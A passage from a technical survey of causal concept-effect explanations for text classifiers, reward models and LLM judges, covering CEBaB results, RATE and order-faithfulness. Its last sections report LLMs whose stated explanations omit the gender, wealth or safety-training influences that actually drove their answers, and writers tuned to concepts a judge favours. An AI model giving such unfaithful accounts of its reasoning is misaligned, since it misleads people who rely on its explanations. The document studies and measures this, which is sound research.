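where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two lists of probabilities agree. The second objective depends on how the proxy receives the signal, and Wu and colleagues tried two ways.

In the token version, they add a new token to the end of the text, with a different token for each aspect and target value. If *x′* is the edited review and *t* is the token for the change, the objective is

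$$L_{\text{token}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x'),\, p(x;\, t)\big)$$

For the lobster review, the proxy's input is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" followed by the token for negative food. Its target is the explained model's output on "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

The hidden-state version uses activation patching during training. In BERT, the researchers divide the 768 numbers of the summary vector in layer 10 into four slices of 192, one for each aspect. They run the proxy on some other review *s* with bad food and copy its food slice into the run on the lobster review. The target is the same as before:

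$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x'),\, p_{H_C \leftarrow H_C(s)}(x)\big)$$

Here *H*<sub>C</sub> is the slice for concept *C*. The review *s* must have the right food label but may differ in everything else. If the food slice also contained information about the service, copying it would bring in information about the service in *s* and make the prediction worse. Training therefore favors keeping information about food, and little else, in that slice. Another objective trains small classifiers to predict each aspect's label from its slice.

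The estimated effect is the proxy's output with the signal minus the explained model's output on the original review. Unlike erasure, this method can represent a change to any value, including from positive to negative. The proxy was also trained on patched hidden states, so they are less likely to make it behave erratically, as edited states can in an ordinary model.

### Human-written and sampled pairs

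Wu and colleagues trained their proxies on two kinds of pairs. They took 19,684 human-written pairs from CEBaB's edited training reviews and sampled 74,574 pairs from a smaller set of 1,755 training reviews. The two reviews in each sampled pair had different labels for one aspect and the same labels for the other three. Sampled pairs are much cheaper to produce because they require only labels.

However, sampled pairs contain less information than human-written ones. Any review with the right labels can be paired with the lobster review, whatever its wording, so the proxy can at best predict the explained model's average output over all reviews with those labels. A human editor keeps the details about the lobster and the decor, as well as the diner's style, so the proxy can also learn from human-written pairs how the rest of a particular review affects its new score.

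The next table compares the hidden-state version with the best earlier result by any method for each score. Lower scores are better. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, was another baseline. It wrote counterfactual reviews after seeing a few example pairs.

| Explained model | L2: best of 2022 | L2: proxy, human pairs | Cosine: best of 2022 | Cosine: GPT-3, sampled pairs | Cosine: proxy, sampled pairs | Cosine: proxy, human pairs |
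|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The token version did about equally well. With human-written pairs, its L2 error for BERT was also 0.45. With sampled pairs it was 0.63, still lower than the error of every method in the original study.

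With human-written examples, GPT-3 came close to the proxies without any training. Its L2 errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. The LSTM result beats the hidden-state proxy. With sampled examples, GPT-3 did much worse, and its L2 error of 0.76 for the LSTM was higher than the best result of 2022. The sampled examples paired unrelated reviews, so GPT-3 wrote an unrelated review too. In one review, a diner complains that the food was average and says she and her husband had been excited to visit a famous chef's restaurant. GPT-3's entire version with good service is "The service was amazing and the food was alright."

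Wu and colleagues argue that their proxies do better because of the counterfactual objective, not the extra data. They note that S-Learner, the regression on aspect labels, hardly improved when it received the same pairs (from 0.74 to 0.73 for BERT). But S-Learner uses only a few labels, so it could not have learned much from better texts. Their ablation is more convincing. Removing the patching objective raised the hidden-state proxy's L2 error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79, while removing the slice classifiers raised it only to 0.47. Copying the slice from a random review, instead of one with the right label, also ruined the estimates.

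Some choices in the experiment favour the proxies. The researchers stopped training when the cosine error no longer improved on the development set, which consists of human edits, so even the proxies trained on sampled pairs depended on human-written counterfactuals. They also used the layers and slice widths that scored best on the test set, so the final scores on that set are probably somewhat too good.

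### Replacing the explained model

Wu and colleagues suggest that the proxy could replace the model it explains. The proxies do the original task about as well as the original models. Macro-F1, which averages the accuracy measure F1 over the five ratings, was 0.69 for the hidden-state proxy and 0.70 for the fine-tuned classifier with BERT, 0.71 and 0.70 with RoBERTa, 0.68 and 0.65 with GPT-2, and 0.59 and 0.60 with the LSTM. Deploying the proxy would give an organisation a classifier with a built-in way to estimate concept effects.

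To test this, the researchers measured how well each proxy predicts its own response to an edited review. The hidden-state version trained on human pairs predicted its own responses better than those of the original model. Its L2 error fell from 0.47 to 0.37 for RoBERTa, from 0.41 to 0.36 for GPT-2 and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the LSTM. The token version trained on sampled pairs had the same error in both cases, at 0.63 for BERT, 0.66 for RoBERTa and 0.55 for GPT-2.

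Replacing a model doesn't explain the decisions it has already made, such as why it rejected a job applicant. Two models can also have similar F1 scores but make different decisions. If each labels 70% of texts correctly, they could disagree on as many as 60% of them. The proxy learns to copy the original, so they probably disagree much less, but the F1 scores alone aren't enough to show that.

The proxy's explanations of its own outputs are also far from exact. When it processes an actual edited review, the new information can pass through the whole network, whereas the explanation changes only one slice. Training encourages the two outputs to agree but does not guarantee it. Setting the food slice to "unknown" reduced the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for other aspects.

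The slices can be hard to interpret. In one review, a diner complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the "delicious pasta". Wu and colleagues traced the influence of each word through each slice. In a version without the slice classifiers, the path through the noise slice highlighted "loud", and the food slice contributed positively to the rating, with a score of 1.11. In the full version, its score was −0.88, even though the diner liked the pasta.

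### Rewriting a text with a language model

Gat and colleagues object that each model being explained needs a new proxy. A counterfactual review does not depend on the classifier, so it can be used to explain any number of classifiers. A developer could use one set of rewritten job applications to compare how strongly several screening models respond to gender.

In the generation method, a language model receives the text, the concept to change and the other concepts to keep fixed. The user chooses the fixed concepts from a causal graph. To change the service in a CEBaB review, the user keeps food, ambiance and noise fixed because they may be confounders. The star rating must not be kept fixed, because all four aspects influence it. A writer told to improve the service but keep the review at three stars would have to make something else worse.

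They also tried GPT-4 on a patient's message with three symptoms: a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. To get the direct effect, they asked for a weaker cough with the other symptoms fixed, and GPT-4 changed only the description of the cough. For the total effect, they kept only the loss of taste fixed and told GPT-4 that a cough could affect the throat. The sore throat was clearly milder in one of the two resulting messages and barely changed in the other.

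Both messages could be right, since a weaker cough helps the throat only sometimes. The total effect depends on how often it helps, and GPT-4 may not produce the two outcomes in realistic proportions. Gat and colleagues suggest generating several versions and weighting them by the true probabilities, if these are known.

They tested three generators on CEBaB. Two used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), one with instructions alone and the other with three human-written examples for each aspect, 12 in total. The third was T5-base, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on CEBaB's human-written pairs.

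### Learning to find a match

Generating a new text for every explanation can be slow and expensive, and some organisations cannot send private data to an outside service. Gat and colleagues therefore also developed a matching method that uses ChatGPT only during training. The method encodes each text as a list of numbers. It then considers the candidates that have the desired concept value and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the original.

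An ordinary encoder finds texts with similar content but doesn't know which differences matter. The researchers fine-tuned theirs on four kinds of text for each original review. For the lobster review and a change to good service, their examples are:

| Kind of text | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | only the service |
| Valid match | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | another review with the right labels |
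| Wrong counterfactual | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | the ambiance instead of the service |
| Wrong match | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | another review with the wrong labels |

ChatGPT wrote the counterfactuals, right and wrong. The matches came from the training data, where small classifiers predicted the aspect labels. The encoder should rank the four kinds of text in the order of the table. To achieve this, training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when the original *x* is more similar to the texts in a preferred set *A* than to those in another set *B*:

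$$L(x, A, B) = -\log \frac{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{s(x,a)/\tau} + \sum_{b \in B} e^{s(x,b)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the two encodings, and the constant τ was 0.1. If the preferred text has a similarity of 0.8 and the other has 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 2.13. The full loss adds up six such terms for the different pairs of sets.

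### Scores on CEBaB

The next table gives L2 errors for two of the five classifiers that Gat and colleagues explained. The first is a fine-tuned BERT model, and the second is Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, which rated the reviews without any training on them. Gat and colleagues estimated each effect from either one substitute text or the average over ten.

| Method | BERT, one text | BERT, ten texts | Llama-2, one text | Llama-2, ten texts |
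|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generation* | | | | |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| *Matching* | | | | |
| Learned encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Same predicted labels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa encoder | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
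| Sentence encoder trained on star ratings | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Propensity score | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

"Same predicted labels" is the sampling baseline from the original CEBaB study, where its L2 error for BERT was also 0.81. This match suggests that the scores are roughly comparable with those of the Causal Proxy Models, although Gat and colleagues trained their own classifiers and gave all 24 kinds of concept change equal weight.

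Every generator did much better than every matching method. The learned encoder was the best matching method, but with one match its error for BERT was still 0.70, compared with roughly 0.8 for always estimating no effect. The ranking was the same for direction. With one text, the cosine distances for BERT were 0.28 to 0.35 for generation, 0.55 for the learned encoder and 0.58 for matching on labels.

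Matching by propensity score, a standard method in medicine, did worse than picking a random review with the desired value. It matches texts by their predicted probability of having that value. Two reviews can have the same probability of praising the food and differ in everything else, so the score is a poor measure of their similarity.

The encoder trained on star ratings also had a poor cosine distance for BERT, at 0.79. It probably learned to treat reviews with the same rating as similar. When used to find a version of a two-star review with better food, it would then tend to return another two-star review, which hides the effect of the food. Telling a language model to keep the rating fixed causes the same problem.

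The generators have an advantage specific to CEBaB, because the language models received nearly the same instructions as the editors who wrote its reference texts. Those editors changed one aspect and tried to keep the rest. T5 was trained directly on their work and did better than the far larger ChatGPT, and some of its lead may come from imitating the editors' habits. Matched reviews lack this advantage because other diners wrote them.

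### What the learned encoder adds

With the original pool of candidates, most of the training procedure made no measurable difference. The average L2 error over the five classifiers was 0.65 for the full method and between 0.65 and 0.67 for all nine variants, including one that used no counterfactuals from ChatGPT and another that used no human labels. Fine-tuning did help, since the untrained sentence encoder averaged 0.76. The pool may have been too small for a better ranking to matter, because it contained only about 730 reviews, half of the 1,463 available for training and matching, and only some of them had the desired value.

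The differences were larger when the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, and the learned encoder's error fell to 0.13. Gat and colleagues take this as evidence that matching could be the best method given the right candidates. However, these human-written texts are also the benchmark's reference texts, so the error is zero whenever the encoder picks the correct one. The test shows that the encoder can recognise a counterfactual when one is available, but not how accurate matching would be with a larger pool of ordinary reviews.

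Adding wrong counterfactuals to the pool tested whether the method could avoid selecting them. The full method's error rose to 0.70. A variant trained without wrong counterfactuals had an error of 0.83, because it tended to select slightly edited copies of the original even when the edit had changed the wrong concept.

### Averaging over several texts

Using ten texts instead of one lowered the L2 error of every method. For BERT, averaging ten random reviews with the desired value gave a lower error (0.78) than using one review with matching labels for all four aspects (0.81). Comparing methods on single matches therefore partly measures how much random variation each method leaves in.

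Averaging over several matches helps because their differences in wording partly cancel out. But each additional match is less similar to the original, so using too many increases the error. With the learned encoder, the error in explaining DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was lowest at about 20 matches and returned to the single-match level at 100.

Some error would remain even with ideal substitutes, because the reference is only one editor's version. If the substitutes and the reference all varied independently around the same average with standard deviation σ, the typical squared error from averaging *K* substitutes would be σ² + σ²/*K*. Going from one substitute to ten would reduce it from 2σ² to 1.1σ², which lowers the typical distance by about 26%.

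The actual reductions for BERT were smaller, at 14% for T5, 7% for ChatGPT with examples and 10% for the learned encoder. The substitutes must therefore share some errors, and more sampling cannot remove those. Ten versions by ChatGPT, for example, probably resemble one another more than ten versions by different people would.

### Running times

Explaining one review took 0.03 seconds with the learned encoder, 0.84 seconds with T5 and about 2.5 seconds with ChatGPT. Explaining 100 reviews took 0.27, 84 and about 250 seconds, respectively. Gat and colleagues describe their matching method as up to 1,000 times faster.

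That figure comes from processing the 100 reviews together when matching but one after another when generating. For a single review, the encoder was about 28 times as fast as T5 and about 80 times as fast as ChatGPT. Generating ten versions instead of one increased T5's time only from 0.84 to 1.03 seconds.

The work done for either method can be reused across classifiers. Once the counterfactual texts exist, explaining another classifier only requires running it on them. In 2022, Wu and colleagues paid only about $50 to have GPT-3 write roughly 4,000 reviews. Matching is more attractive when new texts arrive constantly and each needs an immediate explanation, but it requires training a separate encoder for every concept.

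### A second test on tweets

To check their results on another task, Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark with GPT-4. They started with 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism or Hillary Clinton. The classifier predicts whether the writer supports the subject, opposes it or is neutral. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job, and each can be unknown.

GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to fit randomly chosen profiles, such as an elderly farmer. The researchers made some profiles more common with certain stances, so that a classifier could learn a biased association. GPT-4 then wrote counterfactual versions of the 500 test tweets, and these versions provide the reference effects. To make matching harder, the researchers limited the candidate pool to tweets about other subjects.

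They explained one classifier trained on the original stance labels and another trained on labels that GPT-4 assigned after rewriting. The concepts had weaker effects on the second classifier, partly because GPT-4 called 65% of the tweets neutral, while only 26% of the original labels were neutral. These are the L2 errors:

| Method | Original labels, one text | Original labels, ten texts | GPT-4 labels, one text | GPT-4 labels, ten texts |
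|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Learned encoder | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same predicted labels | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Random tweet with the new value | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Generation again had the lowest errors by far, but the learned encoder's advantage over the other matching methods almost disappeared. No method predicted direction well. ChatGPT's cosine distances were between 0.61 and 0.74, about twice as high as on CEBaB.

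This is weak support for generation, because the references came from GPT-4 and the estimates from its predecessor, ChatGPT, with very similar prompts. The two models may well share the same stereotypes. When GPT-4 turned a teenager's tweet into a farmer's, it replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and added that the writer had been out in the fields. A reference effect based on such a pair includes the classifier's response to GPT-4's stereotype of how farmers write. When Toker and colleagues derived their references from specified causal equations instead, matching did better than generation.

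### Order-faithfulness

An explanation can be useful even if its numbers are too large or too small. To check whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience, one only needs to know which effect is larger. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks any two concept changes in the same order as their true average effects. If *S* is the method's estimate, then

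$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \text{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

where the expectation on the left is over possible datasets. They regard this as a minimum requirement for any faithful explanation. Toker and colleagues later turned it into a score for explanations of individual texts.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet the requirement. They define an approximate counterfactual as a text *x̃* for which

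$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x') + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

where *x′* is the true counterfactual. Single errors can be large, but they average to zero. The average of *f*(*x̃*) then equals the average of *f*(*x′*), so the estimated effect equals the CaCE in expectation. Two estimates that are correct on average must also be in the correct order.

They also prove that non-causal methods can fail. A method is non-causal if it uses only the existing texts, the model's outputs on them and the value of the concept in each text, as the plain comparison of averages does.

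For example, in a set of restaurant reviews, every review with good food might also mention wine, while no review with bad food does. Classifier A adds 0.3 to its score for good food, while classifier B adds 0.3 for wine and nothing for food. Both add 0.2 for good service. The two classifiers give identical scores to every existing review, so a non-causal method must explain them identically. But food affects A's score more than service does and has no effect on B's, so the method's ranking of food and service is wrong for at least one of them. The classifiers would give different scores to a review with bad food that still mentions wine.

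The published proof constructs such a case for any data-generating process. It adds a hidden confounder *C*<sub>0</sub> that equals 0 exactly when the concept *C*<sub>1</sub> has its starting value *c*<sub>1</sub>, and defines a new model

$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_1 = c_1] + 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_0 = 0]$$

where *d* is the amount by which the effect of *C*<sub>1</sub> exceeds that of *C*<sub>2</sub>, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the existing data, the two added terms always cancel. An intervention on *C*<sub>1</sub> leaves *C*<sub>0</sub> unchanged, so they no longer cancel. With these signs, however, moving *C*<sub>1</sub> away from *c*<sub>1</sub> raises the output by an additional 2*d*, which makes the larger effect even larger. Exchanging the plus and minus signs repairs the proof, because the effect of *C*<sub>1</sub> then falls by 2*d*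 and ends up below the other by *d*.

### When the errors do not average to zero

The proof for approximate counterfactuals depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors average to zero. Suppose the true effects are 0.30 for food and 0.25 for service. If the substitute texts understate the effect of food by 0.04 and overstate the effect of service by 0.04, the estimates are 0.26 and 0.29, which wrongly ranks service above food. This could easily happen if a language model writes milder complaints about food than diners do, but harsher ones about service.

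Matching can fail in the wine example for the same reason as the plain comparison. No existing review combines bad food with wine, so every match for a change in food also changes the wine, and matching would estimate a food effect of 0.3 for both classifiers. A language model can write the missing combination, but it hasn't been told to keep the wine because nobody has identified wine as a confounder. It might keep the wine because the instructions mention only the food, or remove it along with the praise for the meal.

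The theorem therefore shows only that the two tested methods would be order-faithful if their substitute texts were right on average. A benchmark has to test whether that condition holds. The theorem also does not apply to the competing methods TCAV, INLP and S-Learner, which do not fit the definition of a non-causal method because TCAV and INLP use the model's internal values and S-Learner uses the labels of several concepts at once.

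A method that satisfies the condition can still rank two concepts wrongly on a single dataset, because the guarantee concerns the average over many possible datasets. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.25, an estimate from a small sample could easily reverse their order. The definition also compares signed effects, so a change that lowers a score by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. Determining which concept matters more requires comparing the absolute values of the average effects.

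## 2024 to 2026: concept effects in large language models and reward models

The order-faithfulness guarantee of Gat and colleagues holds only if the errors in rewritten texts average to zero. A language model that corrects every typo breaks this condition, because it makes the same unrequested change each time. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) removes such errors by rewriting each text twice.

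Researchers applied the method to reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a single score for the quality of the response. Developers use these scores to train language models, so if a reward model gives higher scores to long or cheerful answers, the language model can learn to produce them. Other researchers estimated concept effects on large language models that answer questions or evaluate other models' answers.

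### Rewriting twice

Let *R*(*y*) be the score of a response *y*, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be the response after a language model has rewritten it to have the concept (*w* = 1) or not to have it (*w* = 0). For a response without the concept, the usual estimate from a single rewrite is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*y*). RATE replaces the original with a version that has been through the rewriter as well:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the concept} \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

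The average of δ over all responses estimates the causal concept effect.

Suppose that the concept adds 0.5 to the score, and that rewriting always adds 0.2 because it removes the typos:

| Original response | Original score | After one rewrite | After two | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the concept | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has the concept | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

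In the top row, the single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of removing typos as well as the effect of the concept. RATE compares two texts without typos, which score 1.7 and 1.2, and gets 0.5. The single-rewrite error is in the opposite direction in the bottom row, so with equal numbers of both kinds of response the average would also be 0.5. The average is wrong when one kind is more common, or when only one kind has typos to correct.

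The example also assumes that no typos remain after the first rewrite. If each rewrite added another 0.2, the top row would end at 1.4 and RATE would give 0.3.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average if the rewriter's unrequested changes follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the concept, and if these changes add to the score independently of everything else in the response.

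Either could fail. Suppose the concept raises the score by 0.5 in clean text. If the rewriter adds a friendly greeting that raises the score by 0.1, but only when it makes a response positive, the greeting appears in only one of the two texts being compared, and RATE gives 0.6. Or suppose typos lower the score by 0.2 in responses with the concept and have no effect in the others. The concept then raises the score by only 0.3 in the originals with typos, but RATE still gives 0.5 because it only scores the cleaned-up versions.

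The concept can also be hard to define for a given text. When prompted to restore the negative sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Another response, labelled as negative, calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite calls it "wonderful", and the rewrite back calls it "disappointing". The original scores 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the second rewrite 0.051, so the single-rewrite estimate is close to zero and RATE's is about 0.05. The estimates differ because the second rewrite is far more negative than the original.

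Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the target concept changes as intended. They present their assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that a correct estimate is possible even with imperfect rewrites.

### Tests with known effects

For the main test, the researchers added typos only to movie reviews that start with a vowel. The reward model should penalise typos, but its score should not depend on the first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero.

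One review with typos in 30% of its words starts "It wsa great to see" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version to start with "It" again. Both rewrites have no typos and score −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of averages became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE stayed near zero.

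They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which they expected to be near zero. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from the plain comparison rose with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

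Their last test had no known answer, but it checked whether the estimates were stable. As they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the plain comparison gave increasingly large estimates of helpfulness's effect on a reward model's score. The two rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's varied less than the other's.

The second rewrite makes a large difference only in the typo test, which the researchers designed around an error they knew GPT-4o would make. The test shows that the correction works for that kind of error. An error that depends on the direction of the rewrite would be a harder test.

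### Length and sentiment in reward models

Reber and colleagues then examined several reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of comparing responses that also differ in other ways. One model had been built to correct another's biases, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the corrected model improved less on length than the plain comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

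These estimates are for the effect of length alone, since the rewriter was told to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". Longer answers usually contain more information, and a reward model may well score them higher for that, so a language model trained on the scores could still learn to write long answers. The researchers say it is unclear how the effects they measured carry over to a model trained with the reward.

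The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

### Concepts that predict preferences

RATE requires the user to name a concept in advance. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, used a language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, to propose the concepts instead. They wanted to explain how people, reward models and language models acting as judges choose between two responses to the same query.

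Gemini read batches of chosen and rejected responses and suggested why one had won. After merging duplicates, it went through other pairs and marked each concept as 1 if the first response fitted it better, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. A logistic regression then predicted the choice from these marks. In domain *d*, such as travel or law, the probability that the first response wins is

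$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big((b + s^{(d)})^\top x\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where *x* is the list of marks, *b* holds the weights that all domains share and *s*<sup>(d)</sup> holds the adjustments for this domain. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero. The researchers report each concept's importance as the percentage by which one extra point raises the probability, starting from an even chance. This is roughly 50 times the weight, so a weight of 0.1 raises the probability by 5%, from 0.5 to 0.525.

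The data cover eight domains with 800 examples each, half for finding concepts and half for training and testing the regression. Five domains come from Reddit and one from Stack Overflow, where votes show which answer people preferred. The other two are datasets for training language models, one of which contains GPT-4's preferences, although they are labelled human in the results. The twelve sets of choices explained came from humans, two reward models and nine LLM judges, with different prompts for the same model counted as separate judges.

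The regression predicted the LLM judges' choices with 78% to 85% accuracy, the reward models' choices with about 70% and the human choices with about 66%. On the human choices, the best black-box alternative, the combined vote of eight Gemini-1.5-Flash prompts, did no better.

Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights for people. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that readers on Reddit favour answers that sound expert because they cannot check the content.

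Another possible explanation is that when two concepts nearly always agree, this kind of penalty tends to give the weight to one and zero to the other. If answers that seem expert are usually accurate too, the regression could give accuracy no weight even if people care about it.

Calderon and colleagues state that their method "is not causal", because it ignores how the concepts influence one another. Its weights therefore describe predictive relationships. Like S-Learner on CEBaB, the regression separates the labeled concepts from one another but cannot adjust for anything else.

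### Using the weights to win over a judge

One of their experiments does involve an intervention. They told a language model to consider a judge's four most important concepts when answering, and had the judge compare the result with an answer written without this advice. As a control, they gave the writer four random concepts from the same domain. The table shows how often the judge preferred the answer written with advice, with a tie counting as half:

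| Judge | Writer | Top concepts (%) | Random concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.4 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.4 | 45.8 |
| QRM (reward model) | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| QRM (reward model) | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.1 | 36.0 |

The top concepts beat the random ones by 10 to 21 points in every row, so the weights identify something that matters to the judges. But the advice covers four concepts at once, and the writer may change other things while following it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any single concept. In the last row, the advice gave no improvement over an ordinary answer.

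The researchers also used the weights to settle cases in which a judge's choice changed when the two answers swapped places. They asked the judge which answer better fitted the concepts that people weighted more heavily than it did. Gemini-1.5-Flash's choice changed in 21% of cases, and its agreement with people in those cases rose by 5.2 points, compared with 1.8 points when it was asked about random concepts.

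*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also extracts concepts automatically. It confirms known biases of LLM judges and reports new ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) returns to counterfactuals and learns its explanations from a reward model's preferences on edited responses. It prompts for mechanisms that a small edit could add or remove, including real improvements, such as better reasoning, and shortcuts, such as needless length or "prestige language".

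### Stated reasons and measured effects

Researchers can also ask a large language model to explain its own answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It picked the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

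To measure this kind of mismatch, they compare two numbers for each concept. The causal effect (CE) is the change in the model's answers when the concept changes and everything else stays the same:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\Vert\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *Y* is the answer, 𝒞′ is the set of alternative values, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, the probability of choosing the 54-year-old goes from 0.26 to 0.70, which gives

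$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and edited questions. The EE of gender is zero. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the model's explanations mostly cite the concepts that change its answer.

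GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote the edited versions, and the researchers collected 50 responses to every version. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate of a distribution and most questions contain only a few concepts, the researchers fitted Bayesian hierarchical models, which use data from other questions to inform the estimates for each one. If gender strongly affects the answers to some questions, the model treats an effect of similar size as more likely in others, though not necessarily in the same direction.

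### Bias questions and medical questions

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ contains ambiguous questions about two people that invite a stereotyped answer, in a version with added details that a model could use as an excuse. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams. These are the faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals:

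| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues remark that the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap so much that a different set of questions could easily change the ranking.

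Individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | EE | GPT-4o: CE | EE | Claude: CE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
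| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The plain correlation between the concepts' effects and how often GPT-4o cited them is −0.50, but the reported score is −0.34 because the hierarchical model pulls it towards the average for the other questions.

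All three models nearly always answered "undetermined". The two GPT models' explanations described the situation as ambiguous. But when the researchers removed mentions of the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes a model avoid judgements about social groups. The explanations don't mention this avoidance. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. GPT-3.5's explanations omitted such biases more often than GPT-4o's, which more often omitted the effect of safety training. A higher faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that the omitted influences are harmless.

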